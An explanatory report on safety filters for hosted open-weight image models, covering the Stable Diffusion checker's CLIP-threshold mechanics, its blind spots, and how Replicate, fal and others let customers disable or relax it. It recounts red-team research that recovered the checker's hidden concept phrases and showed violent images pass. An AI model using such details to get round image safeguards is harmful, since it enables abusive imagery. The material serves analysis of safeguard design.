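# Switches that turn off the safety checker on hosted open-weight image models

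## Who does what when an open-weight image model is hosted

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, using its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model. A model with downloadable weights is called open-weight, whatever its licence permits. Two well-known open-weight families are Stable Diffusion, from Stability AI, and FLUX, from Black Forest Labs.

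Companies such as Replicate and fal run open-weight models on their own machines and charge for the pictures, so customers don't need to own the graphics processors these models require. These hosts often put each picture through a safety checker, a separate classifier that blocks the picture if it looks explicit. Some also let a customer turn the checker off, or ask for it to be turned off, with a disable switch, which is a single setting in a request, such as `disable_safety_checker` or `enable_safety_checker`.

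"Open-weight" is a weaker claim than "open source". The European Open Source AI Index (2026), a public catalogue of AI models' openness, lists no training data or training code for FLUX.2 [dev], one of the main open-weight models, and notes that the Open Source Initiative has not approved its licence. Outsiders therefore cannot rebuild the model or inspect what went into it, but the weights are enough to run it, and whoever runs it chooses which filters to run with it.

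A developer that keeps its weights private can filter every request, because every request passes through its own machines. In *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), Black Forest Labs acknowledges that other people can modify an open-weight model and deploy it without the developer's oversight and without appropriate safeguards, and that the developer cannot withdraw every copy if a flaw turns up after release. Deploying such a model does not always require a data centre. In *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), the company introduced a model that runs on consumer graphics cards with as little as 8 GB of memory. It also offers this model through its own paid service, from $0.009 a picture, so customers can use the same model with the developer's filters or run it at home without any.

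### Four actors and one request

Black Forest Labs' model card (the public description) for FLUX.1 [dev], an earlier open-weight model, includes the sample prompt "A cat holding a sign that says hello world". If someone types this prompt into a greeting-card app, that person is the end user.

The company behind the app is the application builder. It owns no graphics processors and buys pictures from a host. Its server sends the host a request containing the prompt, the picture size, a key that identifies the builder's account, and any other settings the builder wants, which can include the disable switch. The host has a copy of the weights from the upstream developer, the organisation that trained and released the model. The host may screen the prompt before it runs the model. It then passes the picture through the safety checker and sends the result back, and the app shows the cat on the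 card.

Only the application builder writes the request to the host, so the builder decides whether to turn off the safety checker, if the host offers a switch for it. The end user doesn't see the host or the settings. The upstream developer takes no part in the request and may never learn of it.

One person or organisation can fill several of these roles. Black Forest Labs names Replicate and fal on the same card as places to reach its models, but it also runs its own service, where it is both upstream developer and host. A hobbyist who runs FLUX at home through ComfyUI, a front end (an interface for running models on one's own or rented machines), is host, builder and end user. The chain can also include an aggregator, a service that passes the builder's requests on to models at several hosts.

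### Where a safeguard can sit

A safeguard can act at six points along the way from training to the finished picture and after.

| Where it sits | What it does | Who controls it | Can a request setting remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Keeps explicit or illegal pictures out of the training set | Upstream developer | No |
| Weights | Suppresses certain concepts through further training | Upstream developer, or anyone who retrains a copy | No |
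| Prompt filter | Stops a text or an uploaded photograph before the model runs | Whoever runs the model, or the builder's app | Yes, if the host allows it |
| Output checker | Blocks a finished picture | Whoever runs the model, or the builder's app | Yes, if the host allows it |
| Account rules | Warn, suspend or ban a customer | Host; builder for its own users | No |
| Monitoring | Looks for patterns of abuse after the fact | Host; upstream developer from outside | No |

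Filtering the data before training and later training the model against particular concepts both produce weight-level safeguards, which are limits built into the weights and present in every copy of the file. A prompt filter or safety checker is a separate program that runs beside the model, so a host can leave it out or add a switch that turns it off. The host's switch does not affect filters that a builder runs itself.

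The model card Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]* shows one developer trying to cover all six places. The company worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, a nonprofit that fights online abuse, to filter known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) out of the training data. It then trained the model further against producing CSAM and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual or nude pictures of a real person without that person's consent. It supplies prompt and output filters with the code, and its licence requires users of the weights to run filters or review pictures by hand. After release, it watches for abuse and sends takedown requests. It may also ban people, but only from its own service, which doesn't stop them from running weights they have already downloaded.

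According to Stability AI's *Stable Safety*, the company filters the training data for the Stable Diffusion versions it develops alone, and filters prompts and outputs in its own hosted applications. A host that downloads one of those versions therefore gets a model trained on filtered data, but has to supply any prompt and output filters itself.

A host can also let developers adjust some filters without turning them all off. On its own service, Black Forest Labs lets developers adjust the filters for gore and some other categories to suit their use, but it describes no such option for its filters against CSAM and NCII. Under its *Responsible AI Development Policy* (2025), the company helps customers find the right level of moderation for their application, within its usage policy. A switch that turns off a single checker for all explicit content is much less precise.

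Account rules and monitoring still apply when the safety checker is off, but they usually take effect only after the image has been generated. They may also work less well, because a host that relied on the checker's alerts to spot abusive customers no longer gets them.

### The release of August 2022

The detachable checker dates from the first public version of Stable Diffusion. Researchers got the model on 10 August 2022, and the public release followed on 22 August. Stability AI said in its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* that Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the work, and that the model ran on consumer graphics cards with under 10 GB of memory. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) examined the code's history for *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* and found that the safety checker was added only three days before the public release.

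Esser's *Merge branch 'add_safety_checker'* made a small change to the script that runs Stable Diffusion. It did not change the model, which can generate images without the checker. The new script loads the checker as separate software, runs it on each picture Stable Diffusion produces, and saves the result. The checker soon had its own download page, *stable-diffusion-safety-checker* (2022), from the Munich research group CompVis. Its weights went up on 22 August, the day of the public release.

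Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described the safety checker as part of the package, included by default to remove pictures that "may not be desired by the model user", and added that people could readily adjust its parameters. This describes a convenience for users who don't want to see nudity unexpectedly. The same note made whoever took the licence responsible for using the model ethically and legally. Hugging Face is the platform from which most people download such models. Its *Add safety module functionality to readme* proposed firmer wording for the model card, which said that the intended use of the model "is with the Safety Checker". A host that read both texts could take the checker for an adjustable default or for part of the product as its makers meant it to run.

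Rando and colleagues argued that safety is easier to design in than to add later, and that removing sensitive images from the training set would probably prevent far more misuse than any output filter. They based this on general practice in computer security and did not test it. Stability AI tried a similar approach before the end of that year.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. The company's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* says the training pictures came from LAION-5B, a vast public collection of captioned images from the web, after a filter had removed adult content. The filter is a classifier that scores how likely each picture is to be unsafe, and the developer chooses the score at which a picture is removed. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* gives the threshold for 2.0 as 0.1 and calls it "conservative".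 At that level, the filter removes many pictures that the classifier itself rates as probably harmless.

Users noticed at once. Fortune (2022) reported that the new version made it harder to produce explicit pictures or pictures of celebrities, and that the choice was controversial. The Decoder quoted a moderator of Unstable Diffusion, an online community, who argued that the new tools should be as unrestricted as an artist's brush. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's chief executive, replied that people who wanted explicit pictures could train the model further on such material themselves. He added that no critic had explained to him why it made sense to release a model that contained both explicit content and images of children. Black Forest Labs now gives a similar reason for filtering its own data, saying that a model can combine separately lawful features into an unlawful picture.

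Stability AI loosened the filter on its training data for version 2.1 in response to a different complaint, about pictures of people. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), it reported that the new training set had improved buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes, but that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. The company said the loosened filter still removed adult content but fewer harmless pictures by mistake.

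According to the model card, the filter's cutoff rose from 0.1 to 0.98, so the training set could now include every picture except those the classifier was nearly certain were adult content. The change probably let in some mildly explicit material along with the portraits, so the release note's phrase "still stripped out adult content" is most accurate for the most obvious cases.

Loosening the limit also required more training. Stability AI trained the smaller 2.0 model for another 220,000 steps at the new threshold, and the larger one for 55,000 steps at the old threshold and 155,000 at the new. A customer, by contrast, can loosen a safety checker for a single request by changing one value. When a checker wrongly blocks a picture, one user loses that picture, whereas the training filter's errors on portraits made portraits worse for everyone, and no customer with a good reason could ask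 for an exception.

The strict filter did not make version 2.0 safe by itself. In *Stable Diffusion v2*, a discussion on the forum of the teaching group fast.ai, a developer who ran a Twitter bot reported that explicit pictures were still trivial to produce. This was an informal trial with no count of successes, but it shows that the model could still produce them. The developer also found that the new version had the safety checker off by default and no documentation on how to add it, so they used the one from version 1.5. In *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, samulik had the same problem with 2.1, and another forum member posted code to attach the 2022 checker by hand. Someone whose startup generated lots of images later asked in that thread how much time the checker would add, because even trying it out was too expensive. The first version came with a checker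 that builders had to take steps to remove, whereas in the second they had to add one themselves.

### What weight-level safeguards leave to others

Developers have since added training to prevent particular outputs. Stability AI writes in its annual integrity report that it attacks its own models before release and then trains out the harmful concepts it finds. It tested Stable Diffusion 3 this way with a British police unit, and the testers could not produce any CSAM.

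Black Forest Labs hired the firm Cinder to try nearly 4,000 prompts on the FLUX.2 models and their competitors, some with text alone and some with uploaded photographs. The extra training cut successful attacks by 77 to 98 per cent compared with earlier versions of the same models, and the released models failed less than a tenth as often as other popular open-weight models. These are large effects, but the developer commissioned the test, and the absolute failure rates are unknown because it published its comparison with competitors relative to the worst performer. The test also could not measure how well the safeguards hold up when somebody retrains the weights, the route that Mostaque had pointed out to his critics. Black Forest Labs expects its models to resist retraining better than others do, but has not yet demonstrated this.

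The company relies on ordinary moderation by whoever deploys the model to handle the attacks that still succeed, and in Cinder's later tests such moderation stopped nearly all of them. The upstream developer depends on filters that others must run and can switch off. A host runs a filter and offers a switch to turn it off, an application builder uses the switch, and an end user who may know nothing about it types the prompt. This leaves open who has a duty to prevent the harm that the filter would have stopped.

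## How the safety checker works and what it misses

The harm a safety checker prevents depends on what it can recognise. Stable Diffusion's 2022 checker recognises only sexual content, using a rule a few lines long. Replicate's public code for running FLUX.1 still includes this checker, four years and several model generations later.

### From a picture to a yes or a no

The checker examines only the finished picture, not the prompt. It first passes the picture to CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pictures paired with captions. CLIP has one half for pictures and one for text, and each half turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 here) that can be imagined as an arrow. Training pulled the arrow for each picture towards the arrow for its caption, so the arrow for a photograph of a dog ends up closer to the arrow for "a dog" than to the one for "a bicycle".

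Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows align in direction, using the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

The checker's developers ran 17 short English phrases, such as "nude" and "explicit content", through CLIP's text encoder and stored the resulting vectors. The checker computes the similarity between each new picture's CLIP vector and each stored vector, then compares it with that phrase's own threshold. Rando and colleagues list thresholds from 0.18, for "sexual", to 0.22. Similarity can go up to 1, but CLIP rarely gives a picture and a phrase a high similarity even when they match well, so these thresholds are not as low as they seem.

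If an image's similarity to any one of the 17 concepts exceeds that concept's threshold, the user gets a black rectangle instead of the picture. The checker does not weigh concepts against each other and cannot consider the picture's purpose, so a medical illustration goes through the same comparisons as a pornographic one.

### The stricter rule for pictures of children

The checker also stores three "special care" concepts that represent children: "young girl", "young child" and "little girl". When a picture matches one of these, the checker lowers all 17 of the other thresholds by 0.01, which makes it stricter about sexual content. The match alone does not block the picture.

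The exact rule is in diffusers, the free library that Hugging Face maintains for running image models. Let *v* be the embedding of the picture, *c* a sexual concept with threshold *t*, and *s* a special care concept with threshold *u*. Then:

```
a = 0.01   if cos(v, s) − u > 0 for at least one of the 3 special care concepts
a = 0      otherwise

Block the picture if cos(v, c) − t + a > 0
for at least one of the 17 sexual concepts.
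```

The code rounds each result to three decimal places before comparing it with zero, so a picture has to exceed a threshold by about 0.0005 to count. An appendix to Rando and colleagues' paper describes the adjustment backwards, adding the 0.01 when no special care concept matches, but the paper's main text agrees with the code.

An example with real thresholds but invented similarities shows how the adjustment can turn a pass into a block. Suppose a model generates a picture of a family on a beach, and its similarity to "nude" is 0.184. The threshold for "nude" is 0.19, and 0.184 − 0.19 = −0.006, so the picture would pass if no special care concept matched. But its similarity to "young child" is 0.231, which is above that concept's threshold of 0.22. The checker therefore adds 0.01 to the "nude" result, which raises it to 0.004, and blocks the picture because the result is above zero.

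An adjustment of 0.01 is significant because the 17 thresholds lie within 0.04 of each other. It can also make the checker flag harmless images, such as the example of a family sitting on a beach.

The rule for children is part of the checker, so a disable switch that turns off the checker turns off this rule too.

Anyone who runs the code can also make the checker stricter for all pictures by raising the starting value of the adjustment above zero. According to a comment beside that line, this increases the chance of "filtering benign images". Boykis (2022), who walked through the code, saw this hand-set number as a sign that content safety is still "a very human-judgment driven task", even for an advanced model.

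### What the 17 concepts leave out

The makers published the 17 vectors but not the phrases behind them, so a builder who read the code could see how the checker worked but not what it screened for. Rando and colleagues guessed at the phrases by running thousands of common English words, swear words, names of body parts and names of Reddit forums through CLIP's text encoder and looking for vectors that matched the stored ones. A run took about a minute on a graphics card that rented for less than a dollar. They recovered 15 of the 17 phrases exactly and made close guesses at the other two.

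After publishing, Rando and colleagues learned that the phrases were already online in plain text. LAION, the organisation behind the LAION-5B training pictures, had put them in a repository that the checker's documentation didn't link to. That list confirmed the recovered phrases and supplied the missing ones, one of which concerns naked children. It also had five "special care" concepts, while the checker uses three of them. The researchers could not explain the difference.

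All 17 concepts concern nudity or sex, and none covers violence, gore or self-harm. When Rando and colleagues generated violent pictures, including violence against children, the checker did not block them. It also misses some sexually explicit pictures.

The checker also does not identify the people in a picture, so it cannot distinguish NCII from a nude picture of an invented person. It blocks either one only if it detects the nudity. None of its 17 concepts covers a degrading picture of a real person who is clothed.

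The Stable Diffusion team told Rando and colleagues that it had hidden the phrases to spare users from explicit language, and acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect. The researchers thought this reason was fair but insufficient. A builder who doesn't know that the checker ignores violence has no reason to add a second filter for it. Their argument is persuasive, particularly because the team could have protected users by putting the list behind a content warning.

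The checker had no model card when Rando and colleagues studied it in September 2022. The card that CompVis later produced with Ezi Ozoani and the Hugging Face team still has "More information needed" in many fields, including the contact field.

### How often the checker is wrong

A safety checker can block a harmless picture (a false positive) or let an explicit one through (a false negative). Moving the thresholds reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

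The best-known false positives come from a test by Rando and colleagues, who asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit. The checker blocked 8 of 15 attempts, although none of the pictures was explicit. When they replaced his name with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none. The blocked pictures shown in their paper all crossed the threshold for "nsfw" (not safe for work), and some also crossed those for "uncensored" and "18+".

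This happens because CLIP places pictures of Trump unusually close to these phrases. CLIP learned from captioned pictures, so it may have picked up the association from the words people put beside photographs of him. An application builder could not have predicted this from the list of concepts. The checker made the same kind of mistake with some abstract pictures by the artist Hannu Töyrylä, matching them to both "nude" and one of the concepts for children.

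The eight blocked pictures out of 15 came from a single prompt, which the researchers reported because it went wrong, so the figure is not an error rate for the checker. Even for that prompt, 15 attempts are so few that the true share of blocked pictures could be anywhere from about 27 to 79 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Measuring the checker's false positive rate would require running it on a large sample of harmless pictures like those that customers make. Rando and colleagues did not attempt this, and they describe their tests as not exhaustive.

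Other researchers also found the checker too strict. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski (2023) chose different classifiers to study inappropriate pictures because of the checker's "high false positive rate", but gave no figure when explaining the choice. Schramowski still considered the checker suitable for warning users and for keeping potentially inappropriate pictures off the screen. Stability AI gave it a similar purpose in 2022.

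The missing figure matters because even a low false positive rate can produce mostly wrong blocks when few pictures are explicit. In an invented example, a host generates a million pictures, 1 per cent of them explicit, and its checker catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the rest. The checker would block 9,000 explicit pictures and 49,500 harmless ones, so about 85 per cent of its blocks would be mistakes. At a host whose customers mostly make explicit pictures, few of the same checker's blocks would be mistakes. One can therefore learn little about a particular host from a laboratory error rate without also knowing what its customers ask for.

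*Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) announces an open-weight classifier for text and images from the French AI company Mistral. The classifier takes its rules in plain language when it runs, so a host could write that swimwear and medical drawings are acceptable and sexual pictures are not, and later change the policy without retraining it. With the 2022 checker, a host can only move thresholds on 17 fixed phrases. Mistral reports that its model matches classifiers up to seven times its size on text, sets a new record on combined text and images, and runs on one graphics card with 16 GB of memory. Such comparisons help a host choose between classifiers, but they don't measure how many of its own customers' harmless pictures the best one would block.

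In Black Forest Labs' tests with Cinder, every prompt in the comparison was an attempt at abuse, so a filter that blocked every picture would have done perfectly.

### Who put the checker on SDXL and FLUX

The standard software for running models like SDXL (Stability AI's successor to Stable Diffusion 2) and FLUX contains no safety checker. A customer could easily think that the checker is part of the model, because Replicate writes on its help page *Safety checking* that these models "include a safety checker" against nudity, violence and other unsafe content.

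Most developers who work with diffusers run a model through a pipeline, a bundle of the components that turn a prompt into a picture. The pipeline for the first version of Stable Diffusion includes the 2022 checker. For SDXL, Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* lists the image-generating network, the components that read the prompt, and an optional tool for adding a watermark, but no checker. A developer asked about this in the Hugging Face forum thread *SDXL Safety Checker*, and the reply confirmed that the SDXL pipeline has no checker and gave code for attaching the 2022 one by hand.

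An old checker works with a new model because the checker needs only the finished picture. Someone in samulik's thread about Stable Diffusion 2.1 had similarly said they didn't believe anyone had trained the checker for a specific version.

The FLUX pipeline has no checker either. Hugging Face's *Flux* lists CLIP among the pipeline's components, in the same version that the 2022 checker uses, but FLUX uses only CLIP's text half, to process the prompt. The pipeline has no stored concepts or thresholds for judging a picture.

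Replicate therefore added the checker itself. It lists safety checkers from CompVis and Falcons.ai among the features of *cog-flux*, its public code for running FLUX.1. This code powers two of the FLUX models on Replicate's platform, flux-schnell and flux-dev, according to Replicate's description as reproduced in the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms. For SDXL, Replicate's code imports the 2022 checker from the part of diffusers for the older Stable Diffusion models.

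Replicate's help page may also be wrong to suggest that the checker catches violence. The CompVis checker has no concept for violence, and the Falcons.ai classifier gives only one general score for unsafe content. A builder who relied on the help page might assume that leaving the checker on would screen out gore.

fal has a filter of its own too. Its toolkit for developers includes a function that takes the address of a picture and returns the probability that the picture is unsafe for work, leaving the developer to decide how high a probability is too high. fal's reference page for the function doesn't connect it to particular hosted models, so the function alone doesn't establish which classifier fal's own switch controls.

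### The filters in Black Forest Labs' own code

Black Forest Labs supplies filters separately from the weights. Its code repository for FLUX.1 includes a script that generates a picture and then runs the Falcons.ai classifier on it. If the classifier's score, which ranges from 0 to 1, is below 0.85, the script saves the picture. Otherwise it discards the picture and prints a warning that it may be unsafe for work. Stability AI's repository for SDXL also contains a separate script for detecting explicit pictures.

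| Model | Checker in the standard diffusers pipeline | Filter in the developer's own code |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | The 2022 checker | The 2022 checker |
| SDXL | None | A separate detection script |
| FLUX.1 | None | The Falcons.ai classifier, in the script that runs the model |

The developer's script for FLUX.1 runs a filter by default, while diffusers runs the same weights without one. The model card for a later version made with the company Krea, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, repeats the developer's filtering requirement and says that the filters are in the developer's GitHub repository. But the sample code on the card uses the diffusers pipeline and saves the generated image without any check, so a beginner who copied it would have no filter.

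The company's later filters cover more than nudity. For FLUX.1 Kontext, a model that edits uploaded photographs, the company added a filter built on Pixtral, a Mistral model that can answer questions about pictures. Users have to install the company's code and run the filter themselves on each picture they generate.

*flux-content-filter*, a tool by the Replicate user lucataco, appears to package the same filters separately. In a sample run from July 2025, it gave a picture a score of 0.00016 for explicit content, far below the threshold of 0.85, but still flagged it for showing a public figure and for possible copyright problems. The 2022 checker looks for neither. The check took 1.2 seconds, a noticeable delay for a host that sells fast generation.

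The filters included with the FLUX.2 code likewise check for intellectual property infringement as well as explicit material, according to the model card Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*.

The developer of FLUX.1 Kontext can enforce more on its own paid service. It says that an outside company, Hive, supplies the service's filters against child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery, and that customers cannot adjust or remove them. NVIDIA, which offers a trial of the model, reproduces this statement.

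On Replicate's SDXL and FLUX.1 models, the disable switch removes a filter that Replicate chose and installed. On the first version of Stable Diffusion, such a switch would have turned off a component that came with the release. FLUX.1 is less clear-cut than SDXL because one of Replicate's two checkers is the classifier that Black Forest Labs uses in its own script, and Replicate may have followed the developer's example in choosing it.

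## What the disable switch does on each platform

A host that installs its own safety checker also decides who may turn it off. Replicate lets any customer who uses its API do so. fal did the same in the spring of 2026, but by December customers needed fal's permission.

A disable switch is a true-or-false field that an application builder can set separately for each request. Given the same prompt, settings and seed (the number that fixes the model's random starting point), the model produces the same picture whether the checker is on or off. If the checker would have passed the picture, turning it off makes no visible difference.

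On Replicate, a builder turns the safety checker off by setting `disable_safety_checker` to true, and on fal by setting `enable_safety_checker` to false. Both hosts leave the checker on when a request omits the field.

A switch that anyone can use is one of four designs, and some platforms combine several of them.

| Design | Examples | What a customer can do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free switch | Replicate's API for SDXL and FLUX; fal in spring 2026 | Turn the checker off in any request | The customer |
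| Authorised switch | fal in December 2026; Stability AI's own service | Relax or turn off the filter once the host has approved the account | The host, account by account |
| Tolerance scale | Black Forest Labs' API | Make moderation looser or stricter, but not turn it off | The customer, within the host's limits |
| Fixed filter | Black Forest Labs' CSAM and NCII filters; the checker on Replicate's web pages | Nothing | The host |

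### Replicate's free switch

Replicate's settings for a FLUX model that accepts add-on weights list `disable_safety_checker` as false by default and "only available through the API", so people using the form on Replicate's website cannot turn the checker off. Replicate keeps it on there for SDXL, FLUX and all versions of either that people have trained further, including any trained on explicit material. This commitment does not cover the other image models on its site.

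The company keeps the checker on for the website to protect users from unsafe content. It offers the switch because the checker can block harmless pictures and because developers may prefer their own safety model or an outside service.

These reasons fit the difference between the website, where Replicate deals directly with the end user, and the API, where a customer may have its own application and filters. But Replicate does not require API customers to have another filter before they use the switch, and the request has no field for naming one. A museum whose images of statues keep getting blocked and a customer who wants pornography send the same value. The website rule does little to stop the customer who wants pornography, because that customer can use the API instead.

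Replicate's founders recalled on Cloudflare's blog that many products built on their platform ran a single model behind a polished interface. If a company with such a product turns off the checker in its code, it does so for everyone who uses the product.

In November 2025, Replicate (2025) announced that it was joining Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, and promised that the API would not change and that existing models would keep working. Replicate kept the switch after the purchase. It explained the switch the same way in January 2026 as in January 2025, and the FLUX model's list of settings still included it in August 2026.

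### How fal restricted its switch

In the spring of 2026, fal's switch worked much like Replicate's. On 24 May, fal's *Common Model Arguments*, a guide to settings that many of its models share, included sample code for turning the checker off. The guide described a classifier that looks for nudity and sexual content in each finished picture. When the classifier flagged a picture, fal replaced it with a black image of the same size and returned a list showing which pictures it had blocked. The switch was unavailable on some models. fal had published the same description by 12 March.

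By 5 December, fal had rewritten the entry. An account now needs fal's authorisation to "request relaxed filtering" by sending the value false. If an unauthorised account sends false, fal keeps the filter on. Customers apply for authorisation through fal's support team.

fal's pages for individual models show that it added the authorisation requirement to its documentation between June and early December 2026. Its *Flux Dev API* page listed the switch for FLUX.1 [dev] on 25 May without mentioning authorisation, and another model page still did not mention it in June. fal later added the requirement to its page for an open-weight FLUX.2 model, and it states on another page that "unauthorized requests are always checked". fal may have begun enforcing the rule somewhat before or after it changed the documentation.

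In May, fal described "disabling" the checker, but its December guide describes only a request for relaxed filtering. An authorised customer therefore cannot assume that setting the switch to `false` removes every filter, and the guide does not specify which checks remain.

Stability AI had already set out a similar arrangement for its own service, in more detail. Its *Custom Safeguards / Request to Disable Default Safeguards* requires a customer to describe how it moderates content and provide evidence that this works, such as a demonstration, case study or certification. The customer must also sign an agreement accepting responsibility for moderating what it generates. Stability AI then decides whether to disable the default safeguards for that customer.

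Stability AI thus asks for the replacement filter that Replicate only suggests. This lets it distinguish the museum from a customer with no moderation, which a true-or-false field cannot do. How well it does so depends on the review, and a customer who demonstrates a filter once may no longer be running it a year later. fal tells customers to contact support, but its guide gives no criteria for approval, so it is harder to judge how strict its authorisation is.

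### The same request by four routes

Suppose the museum shop's poster design app uses FLUX.1 [dev], which both hosts offer, and a visitor asks for a marble statue of Venus in a sunlit gallery. The model produces a harmless picture of a nude statue. Suppose also that each host's checker would mistake it for explicit content. The shop has its own filter, which allows classical art, so it wants the host's checker off.

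An employee first tries the prompt on Replicate's web page. The employee cannot turn the checker off there, so Replicate blocks the statue.

The app then sends the prompt through Replicate's API with `disable_safety_checker` set to true. Replicate skips the checker and returns the image of the statue. The shop did not have to give anyone a reason for turning the checker off, and now only its own filter checks the finished image.

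Next, the shop tries fal from an account without authorisation, with `enable_safety_checker` set to false, but fal runs the checker anyway. If fal still handles blocked pictures as it did in May, the app receives a black image the size of the poster and a list marking the picture as blocked. An app that ignores the list would show the visitor a black poster. The same code would have returned the statue in May, so a builder who missed the change might think the model was faulty.

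Finally, the shop obtains authorisation for its account and sends the same request again. fal can now relax the filter, so the image of the statue will probably pass.

If a shop uses Replicate's API with the host's safety checker off and a visitor asks for a sexual picture of a real person, the outcome depends on the model's training and the shop's filter. On fal, other safeguards might still apply to an authorised account.

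### What else fal runs

fal describes these other safeguards in fal's *Trust & Safety*. One is hash-matching for CSAM, which it set up with Thorn, a nonprofit that builds tools for detecting such material, and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of it in the United States. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The host computes the hash of a picture and compares it with a list of hashes from known abuse pictures, so it can recognise a known picture without keeping a copy.

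Hash-matching works best on pictures that people upload, for example to a model that edits photographs. A newly generated picture usually has no match because nobody has put its hash on the list. Hash-matching therefore cannot replace a classifier, which can judge new pictures.

The same limit applies to fal's work with StopNCII.org, a service run by the Revenge Porn Helpline in partnership with Meta. People who fear that someone will share their intimate pictures can create hashes of them, and participating platforms look for matches. This could stop somebody from uploading a registered picture to fal, but not from turning an ordinary holiday photograph into a nude, because the victim would have had no reason to register the photograph and the nude would be new. fal says it has begun joining the scheme, which doesn't mean that matching already runs on every upload.

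For new material, fal has added OpenAI's moderation service, which it describes as detecting and filtering harmful content in real time. The service returns an overall flag and a score for each category of harm. OpenAI's *Moderation* advises developers to treat the scores as "signals for your application's policy, not as an automatic blocking decision", so the protection depends on what fal does with a high score. fal doesn't say what its thresholds are or whether the service checks every picture from an account with relaxed filtering. If it does check every picture, turning off the nudity checker still leaves a second classifier in place; otherwise, an authorised builder has to rely much more on its own filter.

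fal can also trace a picture to a person, if the builder cooperates. Its `user` field holds an identifier for the end user who made the request, ideally a stable code that contains no name or email address. Without it, fal sees only the builder's account, which may have thousands of people behind it. When somebody reports a picture, fal includes the identifier in the safety report, and the builder can look up whose it is and act against that person alone. The identifier does not change what the model produces or what the checker blocks. It is also only as reliable as the builder, and a company that sells nude pictures of strangers has little reason to identify its own customers.

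fal's head of trust and safety, Bonawitz, in *Building long-term trust in a world where creation moves at the speed*, described the company in May 2026 as infrastructure, closer to a cloud provider than to a social network. Its central principle, he wrote, is to act at once "when we gain actual knowledge of a violation". He called the work with Thorn a proactive safeguard and said the company was still integrating it. A host that waits for actual knowledge needs some way of getting it, and the disable switch removes one source. Requiring authorisation goes further than Bonawitz's principle, because fal now makes a decision about a customer before it knows of any violation.

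Even for customers authorised to relax the nudity filter, fal's *Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate imagery and attempts to get round its filters, whatever the settings. It also prohibits generating "sexually explicit content", which seems to conflict with having a procedure for relaxing that filter. fal says it has a separate policy on which explicit content it permits, so a developer that wants to generate lawful adult material would do well to get written confirmation of what is allowed.

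### Black Forest Labs' scale and its limits

Developers can't turn off the safety checker on Black Forest Labs' own API, but they can adjust its strictness by setting `safety_tolerance` to a whole number. The company's *Why is my prompt getting moderated?*, updated in June 2026, lists 0 as the strictest setting, 5 as the least strict and 2 as the default. The company suggests a higher number if suitable pictures keep getting blocked.

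The scale covers more than the checkers at Replicate and fal do, because Black Forest Labs moderates prompts and uploaded pictures as well as results. A "Request Moderated" response means the company stopped the prompt or upload before running the model, and "Content Moderated" means it ran the model and then withheld the picture. It doesn't charge in either case, so it bears the computing cost of the pictures it withholds.

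Some moderation continues even at a setting of 5, because the filters against child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) described on NVIDIA's page are fixed. A film studio can therefore request more blood without also being able to generate nude images of an actor. A switch for a single nudity checker can't separate these permissions.

However, the effect of a numeric setting is less clear than that of an on/off switch. The help page explains 0, 2 and 5, but not what changes between 2 and 3 or which pictures become acceptable at 5, so developers have to find out by testing.

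Other companies that offer Black Forest Labs' models use different moderation scales. For a FLUX pro model, whose weights are not public, Replicate has a scale from 1 to 6 and no disable switch. fal's page with the authorisation note has both a scale from 1 to 5 and the switch, so a customer can ask for looser moderation even if they can't turn the checker off. Runware's *Black Forest Labs*, a guide from an aggregator, gives a scale from 0 to 6. All three default to 2, but 5 is the loosest setting on fal and the second loosest on Replicate. The ranges may reflect different models or API versions, and a builder who switches services cannot assume that the same number allows the same pictures.

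One host can use different designs for different models. Replicate added its own checker to the open-weight FLUX models it runs, so it can offer an option to skip that checker. For the pro models, it offers only the moderation levels on the scale.

### What aggregators pass on

Cloudflare acts as an aggregator for FLUX.2 [flex], which it labels "Proxied" because it forwards requests to Black Forest Labs. Cloudflare's *FLUX.2 [flex]* offers the developer's scale from 0 to 5, again with 2 as the default and no off switch. The same catalogue includes an image model run by a company called Pruna, for which Cloudflare lists `disable_safety_checker` instead of a scale. The switch is false by default, and Cloudflare mentions no need for authorisation.

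Cloudflare's *Introducing Guardrails in AI Gateway* (2025) announced optional moderation for applications that send their AI traffic through Cloudflare. A builder can choose whether to moderate prompts, responses or both, which kinds of harm to look for, and whether to block harmful content or only flag it. This helps builders who want a filter, but others can leave it off.

Eachlabs, another aggregator, uses the same field name as fal, `enable_safety_checker`, and sets it to true by default. Only some models accept a change to false, and the others "quietly ignore" it. In July 2026, Eachlabs' *NSFW Content* named three models that accepted it, two for Wan video and one for Seedream pictures, and warned that the list might be incomplete. The list included no version of FLUX or Stable Diffusion. When a model ignores the setting, its filter stays on, so a builder who thinks the filter is off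 will have more pictures blocked than expected.

Assuming that the default value, true, means a picture has been checked is the riskier mistake. Eachlabs adds no filter of its own for explicit content and relies on each model's safety system. If a model has no such system, true has no effect. A builder that needs filtering should therefore test each model or run its own filter.

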